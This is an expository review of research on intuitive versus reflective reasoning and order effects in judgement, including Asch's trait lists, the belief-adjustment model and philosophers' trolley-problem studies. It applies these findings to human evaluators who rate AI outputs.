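In a commentary on De Neys's article, Simon Handley, Omid Ghasemi and Michal Bialek question whether correct first answers to logic problems depend much on logic. In many experiments, the conclusion of a valid argument matches the wording of its premises more closely than the conclusion of an invalid one. When Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues wrote invalid arguments whose conclusions matched their premises just as closely, people's intuitions favoured them as strongly as valid ones. Training in logic helped people tell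 valid arguments from invalid ones when they were trying to, but it did not change how matching affected their quick judgements of believability. In later studies where matching and logic favoured different answers, matching had the stronger influence on intuitive responses and logic on reflective ones.

De Neys replies that people have met the correct principles so often, at school and in daily life, that their intuitions probably capture at least part of them. He thinks it unlikely that people have happened to pick up a misleading cue in every area he reviewed. But he acknowledges little direct evidence that practice turns reflective answers into intuitive ones. Handley and colleagues therefore have the better-supported case, at least for logic.

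Their objection matters a good deal for AI outputs, because an evaluator might learn that answers with precise figures and careful caveats are usually correct and start approving such answers at a glance. The ratings would look excellent until a model began to give wrong answers with the same features. A developer who checks evaluators only on ordinary outputs would miss this weakness. The check also needs some wrong answers that look right and some right answers that look wrong.

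The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks De Neys draws too strong a conclusion from the puzzle about how reflection begins. Reflection can start without a correct intuition, because one weak intuition is enough to make a person uncertain. In De Neys's formula, a lone intuition with a strength of 0.3 gives an uncertainty (*U*) of 0.7. De Neys agrees that people can only answer a problem by reflecting when it is so unfamiliar that it prompts no intuition. Exclusivity may therefore hold where evaluators have had no practice, such as when they read a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

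Other commentators think the formula leaves out too much. David Grüning and Joachim Krueger ask what happens when several intuitions favour the same option. A cupcake might appeal with a strength of 0.8 because it is sweet, and an apple with 0.6 because it is tasty and 0.5 because it is healthy. The cupcake wins if people compare only the strongest intuition for each option, but the apple wins if they add the strengths together. De Neys accepts that this is an open question. If people do add them, a pleasant tone, tidy headings and a reassuring length could together outweigh a strong doubt about the dose, even if none of them could alone.

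Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi object that many other things affect how long people think, including instructions, time pressure, relevant knowledge and anxiety. Ian Newman and Valerie Thompson emphasise the feeling of rightness that comes with a first answer. People tend to keep that answer if they feel sure of it and are more likely to think again if they don't. Newman and Thompson add that people can also be certain that something is wrong. For example, most people are sure that Edinburgh isn't the capital of Botswana, though few know which city is. De Neys believes his model can handle such cases, and agrees that it needs to include outside prompts. This is encouraging for evaluators because an instruction or a colleague's question can start reflection in someone who feels no doubt.

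Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak like the model but say that De Neys is attacking a straw man, since no major theorist of reasoning has defended exclusivity since 2000. They note that statistics teachers find the laws of probability so obvious that some can no longer sympathise with students who do not. De Neys replies that Stanovich's own work in 2000 and 2013 explained correct answers as requiring reflection. They disagree about the history, but both sides now accept that a well-practised person can reach the correct answer by intuition.

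### Are there two types of thinking at all?

David Melnikoff and John Bargh would abandon the two-system framework. In their commentary on De Neys, they argue that puzzles about how one system switches on the other arise only because psychologists invented the systems. For the division to be real, fast processes would also have to be effortless and unintentional, and slow ones effortful and intentional. Melnikoff and Bargh say that nobody has shown this, and they list exceptions, such as fast processes that are intentional and spontaneous ones that take effort. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul criticised two-system theories on similar grounds in 2009.

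Melnikoff and Bargh prefer to ask how much time and effort a particular problem takes. They favour models in which people learn from experience when effort helps. Someone who has often done better by ignoring their first hunch on a certain kind of problem will think harder the next time they meet one. If people do learn this way, evaluators who never find out which of their ratings were wrong have little chance to learn when to slow down.

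Brett Hayes, Rachel Stephens and John Dunn also see no need for two types of thinking. They compare reasoning to buying a car, where a person weighs price, reputation and fuel, and some considerations are more complicated or less familiar than others. Existing models of such choices describe in detail how people gather evidence until they have enough to decide.

Evans and Stanovich had answered the earlier critics in 2013 by giving up most of the list of contrasts between intuition and reflection. As Lawson and colleagues summarise their position, autonomy defines intuition and the use of working memory defines reflection, while differences in speed and control are only typical. A fast but intentional process is therefore not a counterexample. Spontaneous processes that take effort seem harder to reconcile with this position, because they appear to combine a defining feature of each type.

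Joshua Greene argues that separate processes, one more emotional and the other more rational, produce the competing responses to a moral dilemma. He accepts De Neys's evidence that neither response is reliably faster. His argument rests instead on evidence that damage to the brain's ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes people far more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while damage to the hippocampus tends to do the opposite. If he is right, emotional judgements are not always fast, and a developer could not remove them just by discarding the fastest ratings.

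De Neys sees no evidence that the two types of thinking differ in kind, and he doubts that anyone can settle whether they do. He keeps the labels because they help researchers organise their ideas. That seems reasonable, provided nobody uses one feature as a measure of another. The critics have a strong case against the popular idea that speed, effortlessness and emotion go together, and a weaker one against the narrower distinction based on working memory. A developer can avoid the dispute by directly measuring what it cares about, usually accuracy.

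### When thinking longer helps

Most experiments on speed compare people who have to hurry with people who have to take their time. If the slower group does better, hurrying may have hurt performance or slowing down may have improved it. Lawson and colleagues separated these explanations by adding a group who worked at their own pace. They gave 1,706 people online 12 problems on which people commonly make statistical errors. One problem describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and asks how likely various statements about her are. Many people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

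| Instruction | Typical time per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

Hurrying lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, while slowing down raised it by 2.7, a difference that was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. People offered a chance of a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer got 61 percent right, about the same as those told to reflect. Removing time pressure from evaluators therefore looks more worthwhile than urging them to think harder. Even the hurried group got more than half the answers right, which again suggests that many correct answers do not need much reflection.

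Accuracy differed more between people with the lowest and highest scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test than between the hurried and reflective groups. Those who scored zero on the test got 42 percent of the problems right, and those with full marks got 70.4 percent. Each extra point on the test was associated with a gain of about 9.5 percentage points, roughly the difference between the hurried and reflective groups.

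At least a day before the main problems, Lawson and colleagues also tested whether people knew the relevant rules, using versions of the problems without a tempting wrong answer. One question was whether Sally's car is more likely to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, or to have Bluetooth speakers and be green. People who did well on these questions did better on the matching harder problems, and knowing the rule a problem required helped more than knowing other rules. Knowing the rule helped high scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test more than low scorers. But people who knew the rule gained no more from being told to reflect than people who didn't. The evidence is therefore stronger for choosing reflective people than for telling people to reflect.

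Large rewards also have a limited effect on accuracy. Lawson and colleagues describe a study in Nairobi in which Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered people the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. People spent much longer on the problems, but accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the Cognitive Reflection Test, correct answers rose from about 35 to 48 percent. Most people can do the arithmetic for at least one of that test's problems, so extra effort can help them find the mistake, but it can't supply a rule they have never learned.

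Judging news headlines is closer to an evaluator's work than solving puzzles about marbles. In 2020 Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook used the two-response method to study how people judge true and false headlines. Given time to reflect, people believed the false headlines less, while their belief in the true ones did not fall in the same way. Reflection therefore helped people tell the two apart rather than just making them more suspicious in general. They presumably knew enough about the world to see why some headlines were implausible, much as an evaluator with some medical knowledge might come to doubt a dose.

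Reflection changes little when the first answer is already right, when the person lacks the knowledge to find the error, or when they use the time to defend their first answer. A long response time can also mean that someone has thought about the problem and still got it wrong. In their commentary on De Neys, Edward Stupple and Linden Ball report that on the lily-pad problem, people who gave wrong answers other than the tempting one took longer on average than those who gave either the tempting answer or the correct one.

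In some tasks, thinking about reasons makes judgements worse. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with trained experts than students who only rated the jams. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people asked for reasons concentrate on whatever is easy to put into words, which may not be what makes a jam good. The study concerns taste and uses the experts' ratings as the standard, so it does not show that analysis harms judgements of fact.

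For some qualities of an AI output, such as whether a condolence message sounds sincere, an evaluator is much like the jam tasters. If they have to list reasons first, they may rate the message on its length or grammar, so it would be safer to take the rating before asking for reasons. But for the paracetamol answer, the evaluator should work out the daily dose before giving a rating.

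## How does the order of evidence change a judgement?

An evaluator who looks up the paracetamol limit before reading the friendly answer may judge the answer more harshly than one who looks it up afterwards. Both end up with the same information, so a difference between their ratings would be an order effect. If hasty judgement causes such effects, reflective evaluators should show fewer of them.

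### Asch's lists of traits

In the classic demonstration, from *Forming impressions of personality*, Asch (1946) read two groups the same six words describing a person. One group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another of 24 heard them in reverse order. Most people in the first group imagined an able person with some shortcomings, while most in the second imagined someone whose problems held back their abilities.

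The words in the middle seemed to change meaning. "Impulsive" and "critical" tended to sound like good qualities after "intelligent" and bad ones after "envious". Asch concluded that the first words set the direction of an impression, and that people interpret later words to fit it.

Another of Asch's experiments supports this. He told 52 people that the first three words in a list of six described one person and the last three another, and only later revealed that all six described the same person. Thirty-two of them then had difficulty forming a single impression, mostly because the two halves seemed contradictory. Only 9 of the 24 people who heard the six words as one list reported difficulty, probably because people in that group reconciled the words as they heard them.

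The earliest words in a description do not always have the most influence. When Asch ended a list of favourable traits with "evasive", some listeners gave the word little weight or ignored it, but others said it changed their whole view of the person.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but small. *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019) reports five experiments with 2,882 people that compared descriptions such as "fun, witty, and vicious" with the same words in reverse. Descriptions that began with a good word had a slight advantage. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an online record of attempts to repeat Asch's study, lists a failed replication from 2014. That replication tested whether warmth dominates impressions, so it is not evidence against the effect of order.

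Order also affects judgements of unemotional material. *Number averaging behavior* reports that people who average a series of numbers give more weight to the early ones.

### Primacy, recency, anchoring and contrast

Asch's result is a primacy effect, in which people combine several pieces of information about one thing and the earliest has the most influence on their final judgement. In a recency effect, the latest has the most influence.

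Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen value on a person's judgement, whether or not that value is evidence. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reviews experiments in which the sentence a prosecutor requested affected the sentence people chose, and others in which obviously random numbers had a similar effect. In one experiment, people decided whether copying 8 percent of a piece of music infringed copyright. Their decisions depended partly on whether they had read a precedent that copying 1 percent was always acceptable or one that copying 50 percent was never acceptable.

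Judging one item can also affect the judgement of a separate item that follows it. In assimilation, the second judgement moves towards the first, as when a mediocre answer seems better because it follows a good one. In a contrast effect, the second judgement moves away from the first, and the same answer seems worse. The evidence for some kinds of assimilation is weak. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer* (McCarthy and colleagues, 2018) combined results from many laboratories that repeated a well-known experiment from 1979. People worked with a set of sentences, either 80 or 20 percent of which described hostile acts, and then judged a character in a story. On average, those given the 80 percent set judged the character only 0.08 scale points more hostile.

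### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model that can produce either primacy or recency. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give its central equation, which in words is

new opinion = old opinion + weight × (value of the new evidence − reference point).

Opinions run from 0 to 1 and evidence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). With a reference point of 0, positive evidence counts as good news and negative evidence as bad news.

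The weight depends on how far the opinion can move. For good news it is 1 minus the old opinion, and for bad news it is the old opinion itself. Someone with an opinion of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 but fall by 0.9. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, because bad news lowers a high opinion more than a low one. The model also multiplies the weight by the person's sensitivity to evidence, which is 1 for someone who responds fully.

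Suppose an evaluator is undecided about a chatbot's medical advice, with an opinion of 0.5. They then see one good answer, worth +0.6, and one bad answer, worth −0.6.

| Order | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good news first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Bad news first | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The two answers are equally strong, but the evaluator ends up with a poor opinion in one order and a fairly good one in the other. This recency effect occurs because the first answer moves the opinion by 0.30, which leaves it further to move back, and the second then moves it by 0.48.

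With full sensitivity, the gap between the two final opinions always equals the strength of the good news multiplied by the strength of the bad, whatever the starting opinion. Here the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two weaker answers worth +0.2 and −0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experimental results consistent with this, with greater recency when the conflicting items were further apart in value.

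The order does not matter when all the evidence is favourable. An answer worth +0.6 moves the evaluator's opinion 60 percent of the way from its current value to 1, and an answer worth +0.3 moves it 30 percent of the way. An evaluator who starts at 0.5 reaches 0.86 after both answers, in either order.

### Short and long series

The example assumes a step-by-step response, in which a person revises their opinion after every item. Someone who gives an opinion only once, in an end-of-sequence response, can combine the items before revising it. The +0.6 and −0.6 then cancel out and the opinion stays at 0.5. If the person gives the first item extra weight while combining them, the result is primacy.

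Complex material is harder to hold in mind, so the model assumes that people revise their opinion as they go along even if nobody asks for it until the end. It also assumes that attention fades during a long series, which makes people less sensitive to later items. If sensitivity had halved by the second answer in the example, good news first would end at 0.56 and bad news first at 0.44. Recency would have become primacy. (The switch comes when sensitivity to the second answer falls below 0.625.)

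In *The Effects of Information Ordering on Investor Perceptions*, Baird and Zelin (2000) describe what the model predicts for mixed evidence. They treat a series of 12 or fewer items as short.

| Series | Simple, one final opinion | Simple, step by step | Complex, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Primacy | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Primacy | Primacy | Primacy |

Baird and Zelin tested the first of these predictions on 92 part-time business students, who read a company president's letter containing six good and six bad statements. Students who read the good news first rated the company's past performance at 4.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.77 for those who read the bad news first. They also rated the company's future higher, at 3.59 compared with 3.35. This is the predicted primacy effect, but order accounted for only about 3 to 5 percent of the variation in ratings.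 Baird and Zelin also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. The difference for past performance would not have met the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

Other predictions have had less support. Pinsker (2011) gave people long series of company news that was all good or all bad. The model predicts primacy for long series, but all three experiments produced recency, including those with 40 items. Pinsker suggests that investors who actively look for information may not lose attention as the model assumes. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, reports a meta-analysis that also undermines key assumptions of the model. It suggests that order effects depend on the amount and type of information, whether people have to rely on memory, and whether they must account for their judgement.

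The number of items is also hard to define outside the laboratory. A chatbot answer might contain five paragraphs, twenty sentences and forty factual claims. Anyone using the equation to forecast evaluators' ratings could predict recency by counting the paragraphs or primacy by counting the sentences. The equation is therefore more useful for showing how order could matter than for predicting whether earlier or later items will have more influence.

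### Who shows order effects?

An average can hide large differences between people. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) had people use a series of four signals to guess which of two states was true, and report their belief after each signal. In one version, each signal had an 80 percent chance of being correct.

According to probability theory, the order of the signals should not change the judgement. The odds start even, and each signal multiplies or divides them by 4, depending on which state it favours. Three signals for one state and one against it therefore leave odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 percent, wherever the opposing signal falls in the series.

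Most people showed almost no order effect. Between a quarter and a third overreacted when the conflicting signal came last, and their final beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when it came earlier. Many of them switched to the state that the evidence as a whole made less likely. The same people tended to overreact from one series to the next, so a developer could probably identify such evaluators by showing them the same evidence in different orders.

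Sarnoff also found a problem with the belief-adjustment model. In its step-by-step version, the next opinion depends only on the current opinion and the new item, so it should not matter whether a person reached 70 percent through a series of signals or was told that 70 percent was the starting probability. But it mattered for nearly everyone, and people who showed no order effects ended up with beliefs up to 15 percentage points more extreme when they had built them up from signals. An evaluator who has seen a run of good answers from an AI model may therefore trust it more than one who has read a summary of the same record.

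### Contests, courts and surveys

Order effects also appear in judgements that have consequences. In 2005 the psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin reported that later performers tended to receive higher scores in the Eurovision Song Contest and in international figure skating. At Eurovision this happened both when juries scored each song immediately and when they waited until the end. She suggested that judges form impressions one performance at a time either way, so postponing the scores may not remove the effect.

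*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports that most studies of trial evidence find recency, where later evidence has more influence, while some find primacy, where earlier evidence does, and others find both. Order can also help people understand evidence. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that evidence was more persuasive when it followed the order of events in the story than when it came in a random order.

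The same paper reports five studies, with 1,023 people in total, that varied the order in which people saw whole cases. In the first study, 199 people considered whether a hospital could let a patient end his life on its premises so that his organs could save two others. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. In small pretests, 82 percent approved in the multiple sclerosis case and 42 percent in the depression case.

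Across the five studies, responses to one case in a pair stayed much the same in either position, while responses to the other depended on whether it came first or second. Some responses moved away from the one given to the preceding case. The cause remains unclear. A wish to look consistent does not easily explain this shift, because it should bring the two responses closer together. One case may draw attention to a fact that people would otherwise overlook in the other, but the researchers did not get the same effect when they tried to make such facts more noticeable directly.

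In surveys, an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In 2002 David Moore distinguished four patterns in pairs of poll questions. The answers may become more alike (assimilation) or further apart (contrast). Both subjects may also be rated more favourably when people are asked about them second, or both may be rated less favourably. In his best-known example, Americans were more likely to call Bill Clinton honest after being asked about Al Gore, and less likely to call Gore honest after being asked about Clinton.

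*Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) measures the effect of asking question A before question B as

*P*(yes to A, then yes to B) + *P*(no to A, then yes to B) − *P*(yes to B alone).

If 60 percent say yes to B on its own, but when A is asked first 35 percent say yes to both and 15 percent say no to A and yes to B, the effect of asking A first is 35 + 15 − 60 = −10 percentage points. In ordinary probability theory, the effect must be zero if asking A doesn't change opinions about B. Some psychologists have therefore borrowed the mathematics of quantum physics, in which one measurement can change the result of the next. Their models can describe all four of Moore's patterns, and one precise prediction matched survey data surprisingly well, except where both subjects were judged less favourably when they came second. The mathematics doesn't require people to answer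 quickly or with feeling.

### When is it reasonable to be influenced by what came before?

Someone who has just caught a chatbot wrongly recommending 12 tablets has good reason to be suspicious of its next medical answer. What they saw before affects how they rate that answer, but this is hardly a mistake on their part.

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish updating effects from genuine order effects. In an updating effect, an earlier case changes the judgement of a later one, much as new information would. A genuine order effect occurs when people who have seen the same cases reach different judgements because they saw them in different orders. An updating effect may be a mistake, for example if the earlier case is irrelevant, but it is not in itself a reason to distrust the judgement.

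The legal studies compared people who judged a case first with people who judged it second. Only the second group had already seen the other case, so the groups differed in information as well as order. Moore's survey comparisons have the same limitation. A better test would let everyone see both cases and then ask for both judgements again. Asch's groups, Sarnoff's participants and the evaluator in the worked example all had the same information by the end, so the differences in their judgements are stronger evidence that order itself has an effect.

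People may also learn from a speaker's choice of which evidence to present. Barnett and colleagues studied this with a game in which a contestant sees five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, and shows one to a judge. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches. A 6-inch stick seems to support this mildly, but if that contestant always shows the longest stick, none of the others can be longer than 6 inches.

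About two-thirds of the 723 participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. Weak evidence made these people less inclined to accept the contestant's claim. Their average belief was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, compared with 50.1 for the other participants. The belief-adjustment equation can produce the same effect with a higher reference point. If a person at 0.5 expects evidence worth at least +0.4 and gets only +0.2, their opinion falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = 0.4. This version fitted the results almost as well as the model Barnett and colleagues preferred, but it does not explain why people's expectations of the contestant predict their reactions.

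An evaluator might similarly conclude from a weak opening argument that the chatbot has no better one. Asch's listeners may have been equally sensible if they assumed that a speaker mentions the most important trait first. Sullivan tested this explanation by telling some people that a person had compiled the list and others that a computer had put it in random order. A random order doesn't indicate importance, so the primacy effect should have disappeared in the second group. Sullivan found no evidence for the explanation, which makes the effect look more genuine.

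### Do order effects show that a judgement was intuitive?

Some order effects may come from intuitive judgement. People who fit each new word to a first impression are doing something close to the easy, automatic interpretation that dual-process theories describe. But a person can also produce an order effect by working through the evidence methodically with a slightly faulty rule.

*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes an updating rule in which a person weighs each new item carefully but gives too little weight to the belief they already hold. This produces a recency effect, in which later items influence the judgement more than earlier ones. If the person retains 80 percent of their existing belief at each step, measured in log odds, the first of four items ends up with about half the influence of the last, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. Overestimating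 or underestimating every new item by the same proportion would not produce an order effect.

Methodical reasoning can produce primacy as well. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes a person who starts with several possible beliefs and uses the first evidence to choose among them. The person then applies the laws of probability correctly to the beliefs they kept. Later evidence cannot fully undo the first choice, so early evidence has a lasting advantage.

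Even a standard rule for handling uncertain evidence can depend on order. Horne and Livengood give the rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

new *P*(*p*) = *P*(*p* | *e*) × new *P*(*e*) + *P*(*p* | not *e*) × new *P*(not *e*).

Suppose an evaluator is trying to read a blurred photograph of a medicine packet. They think a chatbot's answer is 90 percent likely to be safe if the packet shows a limit of 12 tablets, and 10 percent likely otherwise. One look leaves them 80 percent sure that the packet shows this limit, and another leaves them 30 percent sure. If the 30 percent look comes last, the probability that the answer is safe is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. If the 80 percent look comes last, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The evaluator has done the arithmetic correctly both times. A defender of the rule can reply that the two looks are not the same evidence in a different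 order, since what someone learns from a second look depends on the first.

Horne and Livengood reject the argument that order effects make intuition unreliable, partly because it would also apply to deliberate reasoning, memory, perception and what people learn from others. All of these are sensitive to order in some way.

Experiments also give limited support to the idea that more thought removes order effects. In the 1993 experiments on conflicting evidence, recency persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* tested students and academics, who might be expected to know how to combine two research results. The researchers predicted primacy but found recency in both groups, because a failed replication reduced trust in a finding more than a failed first study did.

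One common explanation of anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate until they run out of time or patience. If so, hurrying them should leave the estimate closer to the anchor. Lukas Röseler and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, could not confirm this in four studies with 898 people. In two of the studies, which departed from the usual methods, they found no anchoring at all. Falk Lieder and colleagues argue that stopping early can be a rational use of limited time and mental effort, because accepting a slightly biased estimate may be better than spending another minute improving it.

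None of these experiments compared people with high and low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so reflective people may still be less prone to some order effects. They might, for instance, be more willing to reread the first item, which should help where the problem is memory. But an evaluator who revises a careful opinion after every paragraph could still arrive at 0.32 in one order and 0.68 in the other. If a developer shows each order to half of its evaluators, the average is 0.50, regardless of how much they reflected. Developers can also use this precaution, called counterbalancing, when evaluators compare two AI outputs.

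## Are experts less swayed by order than other people?

If reflection or expertise protects people from order effects, professional philosophers should be less susceptible to them than other people. Their training teaches them to question first reactions, and in 2010 Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Many have also taught or written about the moral dilemmas that psychologists use in experiments.

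Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so researchers cannot mark responses right or wrong as they can with the bat-and-ball problem. Instead, they test whether people who see the cases in a different order reach different verdicts. If they do, something irrelevant has affected their judgement, though people who are unaffected by order could still be consistently mistaken.

### The trolley problem in two orders

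The trolley problem is a family of dilemmas about a runaway vehicle heading for five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert a boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path, which kills him. Many people accept flipping the switch, but most reject pushing the man.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave such dilemmas to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. They report order effects of similar size in all three groups (*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, 2012). Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The following percentages of participants gave Switch and Push the same rating.

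| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The last row covers a subgroup of 91 philosophers who named ethics as a specialism or an area of competence. Their shift was the largest, at 25 percentage points, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

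Two other kinds of dilemma produced similar results. One compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl. The other compared snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer one.

In the trolley cases, order mainly affected judgements of Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, explains that people who see Push first tend to condemn it, and then condemn Switch because it looks similar. People who see Switch first tend to accept it but still condemn Push. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes more generally that order affects only judgements of actions people normally accept, and only straight after a case they find unacceptable.

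Schwitzgebel suspects that order effects arise partly because people want to be consistent. If he is right, reflection may not help much. A philosopher who has just condemned Push may feel pressure to condemn Switch too, and comparing the two more carefully may increase that pressure. Schwitzgebel thinks that warning people about order effects could even strengthen them for this reason, though he finds it equally plausible that a warning would help.

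### From verdicts to principles

Many philosophers explain the difference between Switch and Push with the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In Push, the man's death is the means of saving the five, while in Switch, the death on the side track is a side effect of diverting the boxcar to save them.

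At the end of the 2012 experiment, participants said whether killing one person as a means of saving several was better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62 percent said killing as a means was worse, as the doctrine holds, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen Push first. The gap grew when Schwitzgebel and Cushman also considered the order of the drunk-driving cases. When both pairs were in the order that encouraged people to judge the cases differently, 70 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both were in the opposite order. For the philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

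Philosophers had seen every case by the time they answered, and most already knew the doctrine well. Non-philosophers did not adjust their principles to fit their ratings in this way, perhaps because they did not notice the connection. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophical skill in cases like these is less about applying stable principles than about choosing principles to justify a verdict afterwards. This is close to Haidt's account of moral reasoning, except that here the people with the most training seemed to justify their verdicts this way the most.

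In a comment on Schwitzgebel's summary, Jeremy Pierce objected that reasoning from cases to principles is a respectable method in ethics. Someone who judges Switch and Push differently, and then looks for a principle that explains why, may be doing what they should. Schwitzgebel accepts that people can reach a true principle this way, but he complains that the principle depends on a verdict that would have been different if the cases had come in another order.

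### More time, more reflection, more familiar cases

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), a larger follow-up, tested several ways to reduce the effect. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other trolley case, which was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Like Push, this involves killing someone as a means to save others, but without physical contact.

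Half of the participants received instructions to reflect before answering. They were to think of arguments for and against their first inclination and consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. The response options appeared after a 15-second delay, and participants could then take as long as they liked. The typical time on the first case rose from 49 to 98 seconds. A philosopher who followed the instructions had a good chance of guessing which case would come next.

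The order effect remained. The following percentages of participants gave both cases the same rating.

| Cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

On the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are worse, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of Push and Drop shifted less and in the other direction. Both seemed slightly less bad after Switch, with Push falling from 5.5 to 5.2 and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3. These smaller shifts count against the rule that order affects only judgements of normally acceptable actions, although those judgements clearly moved the most.

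Reflection changed people's answers but did not reliably shrink the gap between the two orders. Across all the trolley cases, 39 percent of those told to reflect gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the others, so people seem to have taken the instruction seriously and found more differences between the cases. In one analysis, philosophers showed a slightly smaller order effect, but this could easily have been chance. The study was probably large enough to detect even a modest advantage for philosophers as a group.

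The experiment was less able to detect differences among philosophers. Some 77 percent of them knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion on these subjects before the experiment, and 20 percent called themselves experts on them. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent rated the cases alike when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. Among all other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. Specialists appear to have done worse, but the comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

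Participants also faced a dilemma that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200, while another has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average. Some participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the safe programme meant 600 people would die. A change in judgement caused by such wording is called a framing effect. In the first dilemma they saw, 79 percent of philosophers chose the risky programme when the wording was about deaths, and 32 percent chose it when the wording was about lives saved. Among other academics, 83 and 43 percent did.

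Order mattered here too. People were less willing to take a risk in a dilemma about deaths after seeing one about lives saved, and more willing to take a risk in a dilemma about lives saved after seeing one about deaths, as if the earlier wording had served as an anchor.

The psychologist David Mandel has defended people who respond to the wording. They may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", in which case their choices make sense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected choices in the second dilemma as much as in the first, but it affected them less. They also expect experts to know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

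Unlike in 2012, philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at almost the same rate whether they had seen Switch first (59 percent) or second (62 percent). Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the original study, too few for a fair comparison. Some irrelevant details still seemed to influence philosophers' principles. For example, 32 percent of those who had seen Drop said that harming someone face to face was better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who had seen Push. But the evidence that the order of cases changes experts' principles now comes mainly from the 2012 study, and is much weaker than the evidence that order changes their verdicts.

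### The expertise defence

These experiments are part of a dispute about how philosophy works. Some philosophers hold that certain moral judgements need no supporting argument. McDonald et al. (2021) explain that this view depends on the claim that the process behind those judgements is reliable, and that critics have cited framing effects as evidence that the process is unreliable.

According to the expertise defence, most experiments tested the wrong people. On this view, the public's inconsistency about trolley problems is no more reason to distrust philosophers than its poor intuitions about infinity are to distrust mathematicians. Tobia et al. argue that proponents of this defence must show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less open to irrelevant influences.

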